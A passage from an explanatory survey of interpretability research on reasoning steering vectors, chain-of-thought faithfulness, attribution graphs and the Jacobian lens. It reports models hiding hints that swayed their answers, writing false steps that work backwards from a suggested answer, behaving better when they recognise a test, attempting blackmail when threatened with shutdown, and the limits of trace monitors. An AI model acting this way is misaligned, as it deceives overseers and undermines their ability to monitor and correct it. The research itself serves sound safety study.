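Park and colleagues also took heads that had emerged after 100 steps of reinforcement learning on school mathematics and scaled them up and down in the original model. Strengthening them by 30% raised the score on MATH from 56 to 60, but halving their strength raised it to 63. If these heads simply improved mathematical reasoning, the two changes should have had opposite effects.

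Users can switch Qwen3-8B's reasoning trace on or off without changing the model's weights. The model scored 80.0 on AIME 2024 with the trace and 30.0 without it. Researchers found no heads that were used only when the trace was on, and more heads were active when it was off. Zeroing some of these extra heads raised the score without the trace to 36.6, which is two more problems solved. A large difference in performance can therefore arise without a separate set of reasoning heads, presumably because writing out the steps lets the model use the same heads more times.

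### COMPASS: a direction for correct answers

In *COMPASS*, Dutta, Thopalli and Narayanaswamy (2026) asked whether they could get ordinary post-trained models to reason by using only the difference between the models' right and wrong answers. They used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Qwen3-4B and Gemma4-12B, and did not compare base and reasoning models. This is a different Dutta from the one who studied the Max problem.

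The researchers asked each model for a direct answer to many mathematics problems and recorded every head's output at the last token of the prompt. For each head, they used the difference-of-means method to compute a direction $\theta$, which is the head's average output before correct answers minus its average before incorrect ones, scaled to length one. Steering adds $\alpha\sigma\theta$ to the head's output, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the head's outputs along $\theta$ and $\alpha$ sets the strength for all heads.

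Many heads distinguish correct from incorrect attempts, but steering most of them has little effect. COMPASS therefore selects heads by their influence on the first word of the answer. If $p_+$ and $p_-$ are the distributions of first tokens in correct and incorrect answers, $W_U$ is the unembedding matrix and $W_O$ turns the head's output into its contribution to the residual stream, the head's score is

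$$s = \big\langle\, W_U^\top (p_+ - p_-),\; W_O\, \sigma\theta \,\big\rangle$$

If 60% of correct answers begin with "To" and 20% of incorrect ones do, "To" gets a weight of 0.4, and a head whose direction makes "To" more likely scores highly. These percentages are invented, but in the paper's example, correct answers most often began with "To" and incorrect ones with a dollar sign. COMPASS steers the eight highest-scoring heads in a group of late layers.

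Accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, rose in all three models. The brackets give the average answer length in tokens.

| Model | Direct answer | With COMPASS | Step-by-step prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 66.8% (93) | 83.7% (143) | 83.4% |
| Qwen3-4B | 76.2% (68) | 89.8% (138) | 92.3% |
| Gemma4-12B | 49.4% (67) | 88.0% (140) | 96.1% |

These gains average 23 points, although the paper's abstract gives 16. On competition problems, Qwen improved from 55.2% to 77.8%, while Llama improved only from 42.4% to 45.2%. Vectors from school mathematics problems also worked on altered versions of them without new training, raising Llama from 60.4% to 71.1% and Qwen from 65.6% to 80.4%.

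The controls are stronger than in most steering research. On the competition problems, Llama scored 40.8% without steering and 45.0% with the selected heads and the correctness direction. It scored 41.1% with random heads from the same layers, and 39.7% with the selected heads and a random direction. In a reversal test on school mathematics, Llama scored 65.0% without steering, 82.9% with steering, and 46.8% with the direction reversed. A single head provided 10 of the 19 points gained with eight heads.

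So the direction has an effect, but it may not represent correctness or reasoning. A model that starts with "To find the total" usually goes on to show its working, and answers that show working are more often right. Even without steering, the average answer was longer than a bare number, so some of the correct attempts probably contained working. The direction may therefore separate attempts with working from those without. In effect, steering overrides the request for a direct answer.

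The location of the heads supports this reading. In one configuration for Llama, all eight were in the last layer, where an intervention can do little except change the next word. Most of the extra computation must happen in later passes, as the model works through what it has written. A useful control would be to start the answer with "To" by hand and see whether that helps as much as steering. If it did, COMPASS would have found an efficient way to select an opening word rather than the place where reasoning happens.

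### Vectors for three kinds of logic

In *Knowledge Vector of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wang and Lei (2026) looked for directions associated with three broader types of reasoning, using a different dataset for each. Deductive reasoning draws a conclusion from stated premises, inductive reasoning generalises from observations, and abductive reasoning looks for the most plausible explanation.

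For each problem, they wrote a strong prompt to support correct reasoning and a weak one intended to make the model fail. They kept the pairs in which the strong prompt succeeded and the weak one failed, and averaged the residual stream over each full response. They then trained a linear probe to distinguish success from failure and used its weights as the steering vector.

In Llama-3.1-8B, the vectors raised deductive accuracy from 49.0% to 55.2% and abductive accuracy from 32.3% to 39.2%. Inductive performance, measured by overlap with a reference answer, rose only from 26.4 to 27.1. Gains in Gemma-2-9B and GPT-OSS-20B were about 2 points or less. In all of these tests, the model always picked its most probable token. When results were averaged over five random samples instead, Llama's abductive accuracy rose only from 39.0% to 39.1%.

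The three vectors were nearly perpendicular, and Wang and Lei conclude from this that models represent the three types of reasoning separately. But Llama's activations have 4,096 dimensions, so two random directions would also be nearly perpendicular, with a typical cosine similarity of about 0.016. The datasets also differ in format as well as logic, and changing the format alone made function vectors for the same relation nearly perpendicular.

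On school mathematics, all three vectors raised Llama's accuracy by similar amounts, from 76.3% to between 77.8% and 78.3%, so each may partly represent something more general than one type of reasoning, such as the difference between a careful response and a poor one. Training the vectors to be more alike, while keeping each close to features associated with its own type of reasoning, improved the results slightly, to 56.5% for deduction and 41.0% for abduction.

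### How these vectors compare with function vectors

All of these methods add a direction to a model's activations, but they build it from different material and test it in different ways.

| Vector | Source of the direction | What it changed |
|---|---|---|
| Function vector | Average outputs of heads that affect the correct answer | Whether a model performed a short task |
| Behaviour vector (Venhoff and colleagues) | Passages that show a behaviour, minus the overall average | How often a reasoning model backtracked or expressed doubt |
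| Category vector in the hybrid | Training to reproduce a reasoning model's tokens | A base model's accuracy in mathematics |
| COMPASS | Correct attempts minus incorrect ones, for each head | Whether a model showed its working, and its accuracy |
| Reasoning-type vector (Wang and Lei) | A probe that separates success from failure | Accuracy on logic problems, by a small amount |

A function vector specifies what to do with an input, such as naming a country's capital. The reasoning vectors are less specific, since a tendency to backtrack or write out working could help with many problems without determining the answer to any. They also affect long responses, in which each sentence influences the next, so an intervention can improve the answer by changing only a few words. A gain in accuracy is therefore weak evidence about what the vector itself contains.

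The hybrid's vectors have the weakest connection to the model's usual processing, because training can find any direction that makes the desired tokens more likely, even one the model doesn't normally use. Function vectors and COMPASS directions at least come from outputs the heads produce.

Researchers could apply the substitute test that Todd and colleagues used on function vectors, replacing the hybrid's category vectors with others that promote the same next tokens. If the substitutes recovered as much of the gap as the originals, the category vectors would be supplying the reasoning model's words. If they recovered much less, that would strengthen the case that the category vectors activate steps the base model can already perform.

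## Does the written reasoning match the computation inside the model?

A steering vector can make a base model write that a result seems too low and then correct it, but this doesn't show that the comment describes how the model found the mistake. People who read a trace as an account of the model's reasoning usually assume that it influences the answer, gives the real reasons for that answer, and leaves out nothing important. Each assumption needs different evidence, and one can be true of a trace when the others are false.

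### Influence, real reasons and completeness

Suppose a user asks, "What is 17 × 6? My colleague got 112." The correct answer is 102, but the model writes "10 × 6 = 60, 7 × 6 = 52, and 60 + 52 = 112." It wrote 52 because that is the number it must add to 60 to reach the colleague's answer. (This example is invented.)

| Claim | How to test it | Result in this example |
|---|---|---|
| The trace influences the answer | Change 52 to 42 and let the model continue | True: the answer becomes 102 |
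| The trace gives the real reasons | Find out where the 52 came from | False: it came from 112 − 60, not from 7 × 6 |
| The trace is complete | Look for causes of the answer that it omits | False: it never mentions the colleague |

In the Mombasa question, a model may use Kenya to retrieve Nairobi before it writes anything. If it then writes "Mombasa is in Kenya", the sentence gives a real reason for the answer but may not influence it. The sentence is also an incomplete explanation if another internal route links Mombasa directly to Nairobi.

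Faithfulness is the degree to which a reasoning trace reflects the computation that produced the answer, so it depends on whether the stated reasons are real and complete. No trace could list every operation in a large network, so researchers check whether it omits causes a reader would want to know about, such as a wrong answer suggested by a colleague. Resampling a sentence in a long trace measures only that sentence's influence, not the trace's faithfulness.

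### Hints that the trace leaves out

Turpin and colleagues (2023) added biases to prompts to test whether models' written explanations omit causes of their answers. In one test, the correct option in every worked example was "(A)". Such biases changed the models' answers, but the explanations rarely mentioned them.

Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic ran similar tests on reasoning models in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They added hints to multiple-choice questions that pointed to wrong answers. According to *Reasoning for No Reason*, a summary by DeepLearning.AI, the hints swayed the models, but the models frequently didn't mention the hints in their reasoning traces.

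These experiments compare a model's answers with and without the hint. In an invented example, the hint changes the answer to the suggested option on 40 of 200 questions, and the trace mentions the hint on 12 of those 40, a disclosure rate of 30%. Researchers have to exclude questions on which the model would have chosen that option anyway. Some of the 40 changes may also be due to chance, because a model can give different answers to the same prompt.

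A low rate of disclosure is good evidence that traces are incomplete, and researchers can measure it without access to the model's internals. But it doesn't show how the model used the hint. The model might have worked through the problem and used the hint to choose between closely matched answers, or it might have built the whole argument to reach the suggested answer. Amii's *Unreliable narrators* (2026) points out that traces sound like something a tutor might say, so a plausible argument doesn't show which of these happened. Researchers have to examine the computation that produced the written steps to find out.

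### Building an attribution graph

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) compares written reasoning with internal computation in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small production model from Anthropic. It uses attribution graphs, which map how features influence one another and the output on a single prompt.

The researchers first trained a cross-layer transcoder with 30 million sparse features to stand in for the model's feedforward layers. They then ran a prompt and recorded which features were active. Because the features only approximate the model's activations, the researchers added "error nodes", which nobody can interpret, to make up the difference. They also copied the attention patterns from the original model and held them fixed.

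With the attention patterns and errors fixed, the direct influence of a source feature $s$ on a target feature $t$ is a simple product:

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s \, w_{s \to t}$$

Here $a_s$ is the activation of the source feature, and $w_{s \to t}$ is how much each unit of that activation adds to the target feature's input. In an invented example, a "Texas" feature has an activation of 3 and each unit adds 0.4 to the input of a feature that promotes "Austin", so the connection has a strength of 1.2. The researchers removed weak connections and grouped related features by hand.

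The resulting graph describes the replacement model, so it is only a hypothesis about the original. To test it, the researchers suppressed a group of features in the original model and checked whether other features and the output changed as the graph predicted. Their method holds activations at set values up to a chosen layer, which guarantees that some effects before that layer will match the graph. They therefore considered changes in the model's output the most important evidence.

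In one example, the model completed "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". The graph contained a path from Dallas to Texas to Austin. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but had little effect on the features for naming a capital. Replacing the Texas features with California features from a similar prompt about Oakland made the model answer "Sacramento".

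The graph also contained a direct path from Dallas to Austin, so a written explanation that mentioned only Texas would be accurate but incomplete. Lindsey and colleagues found several parallel pathways on almost every prompt, as Dutta and colleagues had found in their logic problems. Short explanations are therefore likely to leave out part of the computation even when they are accurate.

### A calculation, a guess and an answer worked out backwards

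Lindsey and colleagues used the same method on three mathematical problems for which the model wrote out its steps.

| Problem | What the model wrote | What the graph showed |
|---|---|---|
| √0.64 | A calculation | The model calculated the square root of 64 |
| cos(23423) | That it was using a calculator | No sign of a calculation |
| cos(23423), to be multiplied by 5, with a suggested final answer of 4 | A value of 0.8 for the cosine | The model divided 4 by 5 |

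In the second problem, the statement about a calculator was false because the model had no access to one. The graph suggests that it guessed the cosine, but the researchers caution that it might have performed a calculation their method could not detect. The guess could also draw on statistics, because the cosine of a random angle is most likely to be near 1 or −1. About 29% of random angles have a cosine within 0.1 of one of those values, although these intervals cover only 10% of the possible range. (This calculation is not from the paper.)

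In the third problem, the user said they had worked out the answer by hand. The model took the 4 from the user's suggestion, divided it by 5, the number it had to multiply by, and got 0.8. Suppressing the features for 4, 5 or division by 5 moved the model's response away from 0.8, so these features helped produce that response.

If the angle is in radians, the true cosine is about 0.755, which is close enough to 0.8 that a rough check of the trace might not have raised suspicion. A written step can be nearly correct even if the model did not use the method it describes.

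The researchers then changed the suggested answer. In the cosine problem, the model consistently wrote a trace that ended at the new suggestion. In the square root problem, it sometimes second-guessed itself but always calculated that √64 is 8 and reached the correct answer. These results are stronger evidence than the graphs alone, because the explanation for each case correctly predicted the model's responses to new prompts.

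The method takes the attention patterns as given, so the graphs do not explain why the model followed the suggestion instead of calculating, which is the part of the process a user would most want to understand.

The method also often fails. Lindsey and colleagues report "satisfying insight" on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they chose their published examples from the successes. Even in those examples, the analysis captures only a small part of what the model does. The one-quarter figure measures how often researchers could learn something from a graph, not how often traces are faithful. The cosine problems were also somewhat artificial, and the researchers already had a clear idea of what they would find.

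In another of their examples, the model planned a rhyme before writing the line that contained it. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model wrote a second line ending in "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model wrote a different line ending in "habit". They found planned words in about half of the poems they examined. A model can therefore choose words to fit a plan it has not yet written, so a reasoning trace may also omit a plan that shaped it.

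### Do sparser features show that a trace is faithful?

Chen, Plaat and van Stein (2026), in *How does Chain of Thought Think?*, used sparse autoencoders and activation patching to test whether chain-of-thought prompting makes reasoning more faithful. They studied two base models, Pythia-70M and Pythia-2.8B, on the school mathematics problems in GSM8K. The chain-of-thought prompt contained three worked examples followed by the problem, while the comparison prompt contained only the problem.

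For each kind of prompt, the researchers trained a separate autoencoder on the residual stream at layer 2, using only the last token. They then replaced selected feature values from the plain prompt with those from the chain-of-thought prompt. With $S$ for the selected features and $\bar S$ for the rest, the patched features were

$$h_{\text{patch}}[S] = h_{\text{CoT}}[S], \qquad h_{\text{patch}}[\bar S] = h_{\text{plain}}[\bar S]$$

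They converted the result back into an activation and measured how much the log probability of the correct answer changed.

In the larger model, the patch consistently raised the probability of the correct answer. In one set of tests, replacing only two features raised the log probability by more than 3.2, which makes the answer about 25 times as probable if the logarithm is natural. That could be an increase from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 400, so it does not show that the model could solve the problem. In the smaller model, the patch's effects were unreliable, and it often lowered the probability of the correct answer.

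Chain-of-thought prompts also made activations sparser, especially in the larger model. GPT-3.5 then wrote a description of each feature, and the researchers scored each description by how well it predicted the feature's activations, with 1 being a perfect correlation. In the larger model, the average score was 0.056 with chain-of-thought prompts and −0.013 without them. The difference was statistically significant, but 0.056 is still very low. In the smaller model, the averages were almost identical, at 0.018 and 0.016.

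The researchers conclude that chain-of-thought prompting makes reasoning more faithful, but only in sufficiently large models. None of their measures supports this, because none compares the written steps with the model's computation. The activations come from the end of the prompt, before the model has written any steps. Also, only the chain-of-thought prompt has worked examples, so the effect of the steps can't be separated from the effect of having examples. The patched features might only signal that the task is a mathematics problem with a numerical answer. A prompt with three examples but no steps would be a better comparison.

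Written reasoning can also be unfaithful even when the features behind it are sparse and have strong causal effects. In the third cosine problem, Lindsey and colleagues traced the answer to a few features with clear meanings, and suppressing them changed the output. The written reasoning was still unfaithful, because the model used those features to work backwards from the user's suggestion.

The patching results also have problems. In the larger model, patching randomly chosen features often worked better than patching those that differed most between the two prompts. The researchers infer that useful information is spread across many features. But they describe drawing the random features from this model's full dictionary of more than 10,000. If the dictionary is sparse, most of those features should be inactive under both prompts, so swapping their values should change almost nothing.

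Some of the gain may therefore come from passing the activation through the autoencoder, which changes it even if no features are swapped. Researchers could check this by encoding and decoding the activation without swapping any features. Separate autoencoders also may not give a feature the same meaning, so the researchers may have swapped unrelated features unless they encoded both activations with the same autoencoder.

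The apparent effect of model size is also uncertain. Two models are too few to establish a threshold, and layer 2 is a third of the way through the smaller model's 6 layers but near the start of the larger model's 32. The experiment gives some evidence that worked examples change early activations in a way that affects the answer, but it doesn't show whether a trace gives the model's real reasons.

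### Looking for concepts that the model has not written

In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic looked for concepts that a model could put into words but may not have written. They used the Jacobian lens, mainly on Claude Sonnet 4.5. For a small change to the residual stream at layer $\ell$ and token $t$, they calculated the effect on the final layer at that token and each later token $t'$. They then averaged these effects over tokens and 1,000 prompts:

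$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right]$$

Multiplying an activation by $J_\ell$, rescaling the result and applying the unembedding matrix $W_U$ gives a ranked list of tokens that the activation, on average, leads the model to produce now or later. The ordinary logit lens is the same calculation without $J_\ell$. The averaging is meant to find concepts that the model can generally express, even if they don't appear in the current response.

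Each token has its own direction at each layer, which is the corresponding row of $W_U J_\ell$. This let the researchers exchange two concepts and leave the rest of the activation unchanged. With the directions for the two words as the columns of $V$, they calculated the activation's coordinates $c = V^\dagger h$, where $V^\dagger$ is the pseudoinverse of $V$, and swapped them:

$$h_{\text{new}} = h + V\big(\sigma(c)-c\big)$$

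The function $\sigma$ swaps the two coordinates. For example, if an activation has hypothetical values of 5 for "spider" and 1 for "ant", it has 1 for "spider" and 5 for "ant" after the swap. In one test, the prompt was "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The lens showed "spider" at intermediate layers, although the word was in neither the prompt nor the answer. Swapping the "spider" and "ant" coordinates changed the model's answer from 8 to 6.

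On 50 prompts of this type, the swap produced the expected new answer 54% of the time in Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. Swapping the intermediate concepts took effect at earlier layers than swapping the answers, which suggests that the model used the concept before it had worked out the answer. This is evidence against the alternative explanation that the swap worked because the "spider" direction already contained some information about the number 8.

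The researchers also tested whether these directions matter more than other information about the same concept. They built a separate vector for each intermediate concept and split it into two parts. One part was a combination of up to 25 lens directions, which usually accounted for only 10–15% of the vector's variance. Swapping this part changed the answer as expected on 61% of 90 prompts, while swapping the rest of the vector did so on 28%. The second rate fell to 6% when the researchers prevented the swap from changing the lens directions for the concept.

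Some advantage is unavoidable because the lens looks for directions with strong effects on the output. That doesn't explain why swapping in "ant" makes the model answer "6" rather than "ant", so the experiments are good evidence that models use these concepts in unwritten reasoning.

### When the text and the internal concepts differ

Gurnee and colleagues also found that what a model reports can differ from what its other behaviour depends on. They gave passages in Spanish and other languages to Sonnet 4.5 and swapped the lens direction for the passage's language with that for another language. In one case, the model answered "French" when asked which language a Spanish passage was in, but still wrote fluent Spanish when asked to continue it. The same pattern held across eight passages.

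A model's behavior and its explanation of that behavior can therefore depend on separate information. The researchers caused this mismatch, so the result shows that it can happen but not how often it happens without intervention.

In another experiment, the researchers forced the model to begin its answer with an option it had previously rejected, such as keeping food cheap over improving animal welfare. The lens then often showed the word "BUT", yet the rest of the answer still supported the forced choice in 88% of cases. The lens may have detected an objection that the model did not write, but this is only a correlation. The researchers did not test whether the representation of "BUT" affected the rest of the answer.

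Sometimes the trace gives a real reason for the model's behaviour. In a version of the blackmail scenario described earlier, Sonnet 4.5 stated that the situation was a test in 71% of its traces and never attempted blackmail in 180 runs. When the researchers removed the directions for words such as "fake", "fictional" and "scenario", statements about being tested fell to 3%, and the model attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 runs (7%). Its recognition of the test therefore seems to have been one cause of its good behaviour. Even with the directions removed, the model still refused in most runs, often on ethical grounds. The comparison was with the unmodified model, so some of the change might also come from disrupting the model more generally.

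The lens also showed "survival" and "threat" while the model was reading that it would be shut down, before it wrote anything. Macar and colleagues found that written statements about survival had almost no effect on blackmail, but they could not rule out an unwritten goal. The lens readings do not settle this, because a model may represent a threat to its survival simply to understand the emails.

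### Whether written steps replace internal ones

To find out which tasks depend on these concepts, Gurnee and colleagues removed the ten strongest lens directions at each token over a range of layers. At the strongest setting, this reduced accuracy on questions like the one about spiders to almost zero. It had little effect on classifying sentiment, extracting answers from a passage or answering multiple-choice questions.

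On GSM8K, the model was much less affected when it wrote its steps than when it answered directly. The researchers suggest that writing an intermediate result reduces the model's need to hold it internally. If so, part of the computation happens through the text, which would support the claim that the trace influences the answer.

However, the design of the ablation may explain some of the difference. The researchers did not remove directions for the ten tokens most likely to come next, because that could prevent the model from writing its next word. "21" is probably among those tokens when the model is about to write it as an intermediate result, but it is less likely to be among them when the model answers directly, so the ablation is more likely to remove it then. Part of the protection may therefore come from this exception and not from having the number in the text. Researchers could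 test this by changing the written number during the ablation and checking whether the model uses the new value.

The lens also decodes only to single tokens, so a concept such as "prompt injection" appears as two separate words. It doesn't show how concepts relate to each other, and researchers can't make sense of some of its readings. In a broader test with countries, months, animals and numbers, swaps succeeded in only 76 of 192 cases, or 101 at double strength. They worked best for countries and poorly for number words. Most of the evidence comes from Anthropic's models, although Hugging Face's *J-Space* includes a small example on an open model.

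### What someone monitoring a trace can detect

Monitorability is how well someone can detect important reasoning or behaviour by reading a model's trace. It does not require complete faithfulness. For example, a monitor looking for blackmail plans needs the trace to include those plans, but not every cause of the model's actions. But a trace can mislead a monitor by giving false reasons, even if it influences the answer, as in the 17 × 6 example.

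Whether a computation appears in the written reasoning probably depends on how long the computation is. A model has to write out parts of a computation that is too long for a single forward pass, but it can do a shorter one without writing any of it down. Dividing 4 by 5 to reach a suggested answer is a short computation, and so is recognising a hint. Monitoring the written reasoning is therefore likely to miss many of the influences that hint experiments test, even if it works well for long plans.

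Internal methods could catch some of what the written reasoning omits. The Jacobian lens takes little compute to run, with only one matrix multiplication per layer once researchers have calculated $J_\ell$. But Gurnee and colleagues do not consider it sufficient for monitoring, because models perform some tasks without using the concepts it detects, and training might make a harmful behaviour so automatic that it no longer depends on those concepts. Attribution graphs are more detailed but often fail to explain how a model responds to a prompt. Lindsey and colleagues warn that if their method finds nothing wrong with a model, this is only weak evidence that the model is safe, because the method could easily have missed a problem.
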